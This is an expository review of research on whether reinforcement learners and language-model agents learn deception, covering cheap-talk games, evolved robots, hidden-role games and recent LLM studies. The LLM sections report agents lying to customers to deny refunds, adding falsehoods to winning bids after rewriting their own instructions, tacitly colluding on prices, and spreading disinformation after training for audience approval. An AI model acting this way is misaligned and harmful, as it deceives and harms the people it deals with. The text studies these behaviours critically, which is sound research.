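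In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested whether common learning rules reach these kinds of equilibria. They compared projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent (a relative of Hedge), an optimistic version of mirror ascent, and PPO (a widely used policy-gradient method for neural networks, applied here to small tables). For each game, they ran every method 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones.

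All four methods almost always succeeded when the game had a single separating or pooling equilibrium that was strict, meaning every player would do worse by changing its action. In games with both a separating and a pooling equilibrium, which one the methods reached depended on the starting point. The methods were less reliable in games with several pooling equilibria.

In the reputation game, by contrast, optimistic mirror ascent reached the equilibrium in every run. The other three methods never did, and kept moving for the whole run, as ordinary gradient learners do in matching pennies. In a version with four types, again only the optimistic method succeeded, but from nearby starting points it took between 6,033 and 10,630 steps, compared with a median of 40.5 in the smaller game.

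The successes in the simplest games are weak evidence about honesty, though, because the senders have little or no reason to influence the receiver. In the games with a single separating equilibrium, the sender gets most of its reward for sending the signal that matches its type. In those with a single pooling equilibrium, it gets more reward from the common signal whatever the receiver does.

### Talk that costs nothing

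Cheap talk gives the sender no such direct incentive. Messages are free and the receiver can't verify them, so a message matters only through the receiver's response. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model from 1982, the sender sees a state $x$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action $y$. Their payoffs are

$$u_S = -(y - x - b)^2, \qquad u_R = -(y - x)^2$$

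The receiver wants its action to equal the state, while the sender wants the action to exceed the state by $b$, the sender's bias. A financial adviser who always wants clients to invest a little more than suits them has this kind of bias.

Full honesty isn't an equilibrium. If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would add $b$ to each one. In every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state is in. At a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the interval it hears, so if the boundary is at $a$, its actions are $a/2$ and $(1+a)/2$. A sender at the boundary must be indifferent, so its preferred action has to lie halfway between them:

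$$a + 0.1 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right)$$

This gives $a = 0.3$, with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. Three intervals are impossible because each must be $4b = 0.4$ longer than the one below it, so the second and third together would be longer than the whole range.

| Outcome at a bias of 0.1 | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.093 |
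| Two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Full information | 0 | 0.01 |

The sender's loss is always 0.01 higher than the receiver's. A receiver that knows the sender's policy responds to each message with the average of the states that produce it, so its errors average out to zero and the sender can't raise the receiver's actions on average. The bias therefore adds $b^2 = 0.01$ to the sender's loss under any policy, and the rest of that loss comes from the receiver's uncertainty about the state. A sender that could commit to a policy would choose to tell the truth, because that removes the uncertainty.

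### The pull to exaggerate

A Q-learning sender can't make that commitment. It learns a separate value for each message in each state, given how the receiver currently responds. Suppose the states are 0.1 apart and reports are truthful at first. In state 0.3, the sender's reward is highest when the receiver's action is 0.4. Reporting 0.3 earns it −0.01 and reporting 0.4 earns 0, so it learns to report 0.4.

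The sender learns to do the same in the other states, reporting one step too high in each. A receiver that adapts then treats a report of 0.4 as 0.3, so the sender in state 0.3 must report 0.5 to get the action it wants, and reports keep inflating. Reports cannot rise past the maximum, so the sender ends up giving the same report in several of the highest states.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies this process with a Q-learning sender. The receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often the sender explores, and best-responds to it. The receiver can't tell whether a particular message was exploratory, and it doesn't try to influence what the sender learns.

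### Shared interests

When the bias is zero, the sender learns to send informative messages even if its messages mean nothing at the start. Suppose the receiver at first chooses 0.5 after every message, and by chance the sender starts to use one message slightly more often in state 0.2. The receiver learns to choose a lower action after that message. The lower action is better for the sender in low states and worse in high ones, so the sender learns to use that message more in low states and other messages in high states.

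Any outcome on which this process settles must reveal the middle state and group the others into pools, with neighbouring pools differing in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative arrangement has pools of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle, with the largest at the extremes. Even this arrangement gives the players 98% of what they could gain from full information. In 1,000 simulations from each of two starting policies, one meaningless and one fully truthful, the players achieved between 98% and 99.7% of that gain.

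Exploration leads the sender to exaggerate even when both players want the same thing. Suppose a truthful sender picks a random message in 20% of rounds. The receiver's best action after a report of $m$ is then $0.8m + 0.1$, because the report may be random and the average state is 0.5. In state 0.1, a truthful report leads to an action of 0.18, while a report of 0 leads to exactly 0.1, so the sender does better by exaggerating. Exploration was almost zero by the end of the simulations, but the learner had already begun pooling, or using one message for several states, while exploration was high. When it reduced exploration very slowly, it nearly always learned to reveal the state fully.

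Simpler learners can do much worse. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied a sender and a receiver that choose each action with probability proportional to the total reward it has brought so far. Both earn 1 if the receiver identifies the state and nothing otherwise. Their expected payoff rises on average, but they may settle on a poor code. With three states and three signals, the sender can end up using one signal for two states and the other two signals for the third, so the pair succeeds only two thirds of the time. This pooling is more harmful than in Calvano and colleagues' model, where confusing two neighbouring states lowers payoffs very little.

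### Inflation without end

Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can't settle on any equilibrium if the sender's bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. If the bias is smaller than that, the truthful report is already closest to what the sender wants.

An equilibrium in which the sender uses one message for each group of states leaves other messages unused. The sender still sends the unused messages occasionally while exploring, equally often in every state, so the receiver responds to them with an action close to 0.5. In some state just below the middle, the sender prefers almost exactly that action, so it learns to send an unused message there and the equilibrium breaks down. If the sender instead spreads a group's states over several messages, small differences in how it uses them grow until the group splits. The pooling equilibria in Sahitaj and colleagues'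 simplest games survive because unused signals in those games give the sender a lower reward whatever the receiver does.

All of Calvano and colleagues' simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 ended in cycles, a process they call an "escalator". Above some cutoff, the sender pools the high states. Below it, the sender in each state keeps switching to a message used in a higher state. The sender eventually stops using the lowest state's old message except when exploring, and that message comes to mean "about average". In states near the middle, the sender then adopts it to avoid sharing a message with lower states, and the process starts again.

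The messages stay informative even though their meanings keep changing. In these simulations, both players earned considerably more on average than in the best equilibrium. The receiver gains because it can tell most of the low states apart, and the sender gains because its loss falls when the receiver's does.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform advising its users on prices might do well to let a learning algorithm give the advice. This depends heavily on users keeping track of what the messages currently mean. The results also hold for a receiver that learns, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues expect a slower receiver to get less information, because the sender would exploit its outdated interpretation of the messages, and suggest that communication might even collapse.

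In 2023, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan simulated cheap talk with reinforcement learners as both sender and receiver. Calvano and colleagues report that the sender in these simulations conveyed substantial information. So useful communication doesn't require a receiver that knows the sender's policy from the start.

### Robots that stopped advertising food

Evolution can shape signals through reward too. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an experiment in which Floreano's group placed small colonies of robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source that looked alike. The robots could signal with light, and a simple neural network controlled each one. The researchers bred new controllers by selecting successful robots and randomly mutating their networks. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*,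 report that a few hundred generations of such selection and mutation are enough to produce sophisticated behaviour, including predator and prey strategies.

In 2009, Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved robots that competed for food. Early generations learned to find the food and flashed their lights at random. Because robots gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and others could use it to find the food and crowd in. Selection then favoured robots that emitted less light near food, but the robots never completely concealed where the food was. As the light became a poorer guide, others relied on it less, so a robot gained less by dimming its light near food.

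A robot that has evolved to associate light with food may treat a dark patch as empty, so a feeding robot that stays dark can mislead it. Once robots no longer rely on light, staying dark only leaves them uninformed about where the food is.

### Rewarding deception directly

In all these cases the reward was for chips, food or a favourable action. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, instead added a reward for misleading others. They built Rescue the General, a game modelled on party games such as Werewolf, in which players don't know who is on their side.

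In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general before they do. A green soldier only harvests trees. Each soldier sees a few tiles around itself, and only the red soldier can see which team others belong to. The soldiers can't send messages, so a soldier reveals its role only by how it moves and shoots.

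The red soldier's bonus depends on how an action should change an observer's belief. Let $\pi_{\text{red}}(a)$ be the probability that a red soldier would take action $a$ in this situation, and let $\bar\pi(a)$ be the average over all the roles the observer thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The bonus is

$$-\log \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

If a red soldier would take the action 10% of the time and the average is 20%, an observer that reasons correctly should halve its probability that the soldier is red. The bonus is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An action typical of red soldiers brings a penalty. The bonus depends on a separate network's estimates of what each observer, given what it has seen, would expect the soldier to do in each role. The soldier therefore incurs no penalty for acting openly if it estimates that no observer would read the action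 as a sign of its role.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four agents with the deception bonus and four without. They kept the bonus to about a quarter of the reward so that agents would still try to win. They report that agents with the bonus deceived other players effectively and also performed better in the game. So agents trained on the ordinary reward alone had failed to learn some useful deception, at least in the training they received. A misleading move in a long game may help the agent only much later, but the bonus rewards it immediately.

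### Is a receiver that knows the policy deceived?

By Fallis and Lewis's standard, a bluff can mislead even an opponent that knows the bluffer's policy. In three-card poker, a player with the queen that sees a bet should lower its probability that the bettor holds the jack from one half to one quarter. If the bettor does hold the jack, the bet has made the player's belief less accurate. Bets still make the player's beliefs more accurate on average, because the bettor usually holds the king.

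The four tests require only that the behaviour misleads, so a false belief about the card is enough to meet them. If the player holding the queen folds, the bluffer wins 1 instead of losing 1, and these wins reinforce bluffing during learning. The bluff is functional deception, even though in equilibrium the other player's calls cancel out its average gain.

Exaggerated reports don't mislead a receiver who has learned to correct for them. If the sender reports one step too high in every state, the receiver correctly infers state 0.3 from a report of 0.4. But the exaggeration began with reports that did mislead. The first few times the sender reported 0.4 in state 0.3, the receiver chose an action close to 0.4, because that report still usually meant state 0.4. The sender gained from the error, and learning reinforced the report. As the exaggeration spread, the reports stopped misleading the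 receiver, but by then reporting another step higher had begun to benefit the sender.

| Behaviour | Misleads | Author gains from the mistake | Reinforced for that reason | Aims at the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned poker bluff | yes, about the card | yes, when the other player folds | yes | no |
| Exaggerated report, receiver keeps up | only while the new report is rare | only while the new report is rare | yes | no |
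| Exaggerated report, receiver lags behind | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Robot staying dark near food | only if others take darkness to mean no food | yes, if they stay away | yes, through selection | no |
| Red soldier trained with the belief bonus | yes | yes | yes, and also for the false belief itself | unclear |

The red soldier's training comes closest to intentional deception, because it explicitly rewarded the soldier for another player's false belief. But after training, Aitchison and colleagues discard the network that estimates those beliefs. The remaining policy acts only on what the soldier has seen, so it may have learned habits that usually mislead, such as staying away from the general while others are watching, without representing what anyone believes.

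Blocking an observer's view, as in the test proposed for the feint, wouldn't settle this, because soldiers see so little of the map that red soldiers were often out of sight during training.

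## Do language-model agents learn to deceive under competition?

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, first from a huge amount of human writing and then from training that rewards useful answers. To turn one into an agent, a programmer describes the situation and the available actions in a prompt, then carries out whatever action the model writes in reply. The agent's policy depends on that prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

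Language-model agents have lied in many experiments, but they may not have learned to lie there. If the weights are fixed and the prompt contains no record of earlier play, the lie is prompted behaviour, which comes from whatever the model learned before the experiment. If the weights are fixed but the prompt grows to include past rounds or the model's notes to itself, the model can adapt in context. Researchers can also train the model further, which changes its weights.

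Only in-context adaptation and further training count as learning. Separating learning from prompted behaviour matters more here than it did for Q-learners, which have to try a feint by chance before reward can reinforce it. A language model was trained on text about fraud, diplomacy and poker, so it can lie in the first round. Evidence of learning therefore has to be a change in how often the model deceives, compared with a measured starting rate. A prompted lie can't pass the reinforcement test for functional deception within the experiment, although the model's earlier training may have reinforced lying.

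### Fixed models under pressure

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of GPT-5 mini play a game for up to 40 turns. Each agent builds industry and military force, can seize industry from a weaker neighbour, and helps to deplete a shared biosphere. Everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. The prompt misleads the agents into believing they can restore it. In some versions, an agent announces whom it will attack next turn, if anyone, and the researchers compare the announcement with what it does.

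The share of announcements that didn't match the next move was 44% when the prompt didn't mention lying and 65% when it gave permission to lie.

These figures count every mismatch as a lie. An agent might sincerely plan to attack a neighbour and drop the plan when that neighbour arms itself, which would look the same as a bluff. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Nearly all the other mismatches were threats the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. But when agents were given permission to lie, the share of announcements that named one target before an attack on another doubled from 17% to 34%, so changes of plan can't explain every mismatch. Asking each agent privately what it intended when it made the announcement would help to distinguish lies from changes of plan.

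Bhandary and colleagues report how the group did as a whole, but not whether the agents that misled others did better than the rest. They attribute the behaviour to prompting, not learning.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that checks what a model knows before scoring it for lying. The model plays a customer-service agent, and the company's policy and the customer's record show that the customer is owed something, such as a refund to their card. The researchers first ask the model, with no customer present, whether the customer is entitled to it, and they score only the cases in which the model answers correctly. The model then talks to a customer played by another model, having been told in a private note that the company wants to avoid paying.

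The researchers tested eighteen models. Under the incentive alone, the agents made a false claim in about a quarter of conversations on average, compared with 69% when the prompt told them to lie. Without the incentive, none of the sixteen models with a reported rate lied in more than 2.1% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied under the incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. All the models had the same incentive, so the differences must come from the models themselves, including how their developers trained them.

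The note never mentions lying, but the refund version tells the agent to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation". Some models may have read this as permission to lie. The score also includes false claims that the knowledge check doesn't cover, such as invented fees. For the fifteen models with stored conversations, the average rate falls from 21.9% to 14.7% if we count only lies in conversations where the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed.

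The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Among the eleven models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with suspicious customers to 58% with trusting ones. The models lied in about 38% of conversations either way. If reward had adapted a policy to these customers, the policy would probably lie more to those who don't check. But the agents could judge a customer's trust only from the conversation, so they may not have known which customers were trusting.

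### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied in-context adaptation in a bidding contest. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private description of its real abilities, costs and timetable. A client chooses between them using only their public statements. Afterwards, the agent being tested reads the transcript, works out what to change, and rewrites its own instructions. The experiment covered six models and 50 contracts. GPT-4o acted as the client and also as an auditor, comparing each bid with the bidder's private description.

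The table shows the range across the six models when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contain a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents were already making false claims in most sessions, so the share of turns with a falsehood is more informative. That share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in every model. This is reasonable evidence that the models adapted towards more deception, but the experiment doesn't show deception appearing where there was none.

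It's less clear that the extra falsehoods won the contracts. An agent that read a losing transcript may also have learned to write a clearer bid or answer the client's concerns. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. But the auditor found more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi K2 after this revision, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided one. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort. They define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, though, so the agents steered towards honesty aren't a reliable honest comparison group.

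Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, this means a population using the strategy can resist a small group using a different one. The experiment allows one revision and doesn't test whether a population can resist such a group. The client also never finds out whether the winning bidder could do the work, so it can't learn to distrust similar bids.

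The agents' written reflections give some evidence about intention. After an unguided revision, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen3-Max in 60%. When the researchers asked the agents to assess their own statements, the agents identified every deception the auditor had found, so the deceptions probably weren't simple errors. The agents still may not have represented the client's beliefs, because they could have known that a claim was false and learned only that such claims tend to win.

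### Four language models set prices

Language models can also adapt to high prices without sending any messages. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used the same kind of market as the Q-learning collusion experiments, but with four sellers. Each seller was a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and it saw the last 20 periods and a short note it had written to itself. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

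| Sellers | Average share of the possible gain over competitive profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted too high, to 2.62 on average, and drove customers away.

Q-learners' high prices collapsed when they were paired with partners they hadn't trained with, but Gemini and Claude reach high prices together without any joint training. Part of the explanation is their opening prices, which they set before seeing any rival's price. In all 220 cases, each Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and each Claude seller at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 periods, after which they almost stopped adjusting them.

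Reliable punishment of undercutting doesn't seem to keep these prices high. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, the sellers never moved far from their opening price and stayed at 3.00, where each earned about 0.034 per period. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.46. Yet the agents described staying at 3.00 as a stable equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. They didn't know the demand formula and, like Q-learners that miss profitable deviations, they had stopped trying other prices.

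The word "collusion", or a form of it, appears in the notes of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in 21% to 34% of periods, but in GPT's notes in only 0.1%. Lee treats the notes only as descriptions, because a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Training models is the most direct way to test whether reward can increase deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how else their behaviour changed.

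| Setting | Gain in success | Change in unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

El and Zou report that this happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

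KnownLieBench also reports training experiments, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One set of runs rewarded the model either for the outcome the company preferred or for the one the customer was owed. In a second set, the reward depended on whether a judge had found a lie. All three training methods adjusted only a small set of added weights. The untrained model lied in 51% of test conversations. Training it on those of its own conversations in which the customer got what they were owed lowered the rate to 40% (95% interval for the change, −18 to −3 percentage points). No reward that favoured the company raised the rate by more than chance could explain.

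The rewards in these studies work differently, so the results need not conflict. In KnownLieBench, the agent ends the case by choosing one of two actions, so it can withhold a refund without convincing anyone. False claims were common in the untrained model's conversations, but only 10% of its practice conversations ended with the outcome the company wanted. Rewarding that outcome therefore gave the model little direct reason to lie and few successful conversations to learn from. El and Zou's models succeed only if an audience responds to what they write. A false claim that appeals to the audience can therefore raise the reward directly, much as a feint raises an evader's reward when it misleads the pursuer.

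This explanation doesn't cover the runs that rewarded lies themselves. In those runs, the rate rose from 47% to 52% with one method and to 55% with another, but the intervals for both increases include zero. The runs were small, with two random seeds each, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings.

The starting rates and the measurements also matter. El and Zou's 188.6% increase in disinformation must be relative, since a share can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, and their other figures presumably are too. An increase of that size nearly triples the starting rate, for example from 1% to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%. A model that already lies half the time can't triple its rate, but a 14% relative increase, like the one in deceptive marketing, would raise KnownLieBench's starting rates by about seven points. That increase is within the interval for all five company-favouring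 setups on Llama, so the null result doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

KnownLieBench also checks that the model knows the relevant fact before it makes a claim. Without this check, a rise in disinformation could include more careless errors as well as more lies. An audience may also reward vivid writing that happens to contain more false claims, even if it would have liked the writing just as much without them. One could test this by training the same models on an audience that sees which claims are false and comparing the results.

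Looking only at whether training rewards lies or honesty can be misleading. After training on conversations that the judge had graded for lies, Llama's lies in conversations without the business incentive succeeded about 77% of the time, up from 41%, whether the training favoured lies or honesty. A reward for lying can't explain the same rise in both cases, so something else about training on those conversations must have caused it.

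### Training one model to steer another

Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA and M-FOS credit a player for its effect on what another player learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS, the model-free method, to language models. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on repeated games with two actions. The players couldn't talk, and each move was a single letter.

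An ordinary learner updates its weights after every match of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five matches, using its total reward from all of them. It also sees a count of past outcomes.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

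In Chicken, the opponent swerves because the shaper drives straight. Swerving is a correct response to that policy, so the shaper doesn't need to deceive it. The results in the other two games exceed the Stackelberg value, about 3.67 in the prisoner's dilemma and zero in matching pennies.

These scores come from matches played after training had stopped. By then, the opponent was cooperating almost every time, so it had probably all but stopped trying defection and rarely discovered that defecting would earn it more reward. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. A useful follow-up would freeze the shaper and let the opponent keep learning with more exploration. If the opponent then learned to defect, the exploitation would depend on the training history, as it did for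 DUOS.

Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play wasn't enough to produce this exploitation, so the longer horizon of the reward seems to matter. The researchers chose that horizon to encourage shaping. The same method also led both players to cooperate in a stag hunt, a game in which hunting together earns the highest reward but hunting alone is safer. Each player's average reward rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

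### How these cases fare on the tests

| Behaviour | Source of the behaviour | Misleads | Author gains from the mistake | Reinforced for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched attack announcements | prompt | sometimes | not measured | no learning in the experiment |
| Denying a known entitlement | prompt | if the customer believes it | sometimes, by meeting the company's objective | no learning in the experiment |
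| False claims in bids | prompt, then revision in context | probably | probably | partly, through the agent's own reflection |
| False claims to win an audience | training | probably | probably | plausible, but not isolated |
| Shaper in the prisoner's dilemma | training | yes, about future play | yes | probably |

The bidding agent's weights don't change, so "reinforced" here means the agent kept or expanded a tactic because it judged the tactic would win. Clearing the agent's notes would remove what it had learned, but not its original tendency to make false claims.

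### How far results from small games carry over

The exact predictions apply poorly to language-model agents. A player in the prisoner's dilemma that can see the last 20 rounds, not just one, has $4^{20}$ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion, and will encounter almost none of them. Proofs that require a learner to try every action in every state therefore give no practical guarantee. When the model faces a history it has never encountered, its behaviour depends on how it generalises from earlier training.

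Starting values, however, matter at least as much as they do for Q-learners. A language model's starting policy comes from its earlier training on text. Even the names of the actions can affect that policy, although they make no difference to a Q-table. Garcia Segura and colleagues could set a model's initial probability of choosing the first of two moves at roughly 25%, 50% or 75% by changing only the letters that stood for the moves.

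Prior knowledge can also shorten the search for a deceptive strategy, since reward only has to make an existing behaviour more common. But prior knowledge can make deception harder to learn too, because reward can't reinforce a lie that the model never tells during training. Some KnownLieBench models hardly ever lied under the incentive. Differences in prior knowledge may explain part of the difference between models better than any equilibrium would.

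The largest gap concerns opponents that change. The client in the bidding contest and the customer in KnownLieBench are fixed models. The customer becomes more suspicious after catching a lie, but only according to a hand-written formula. In cheap talk, a receiver that keeps learning can correct for exaggeration, so lies that work on a fixed audience may stop working on one that adapts. Garcia Segura and colleagues train both players, but neither can send messages. A closer test would train the sender and receiver while they exchange messages, check what the sender knows before it sends one, and then freeze the sender and test it with receivers it had not trained with.
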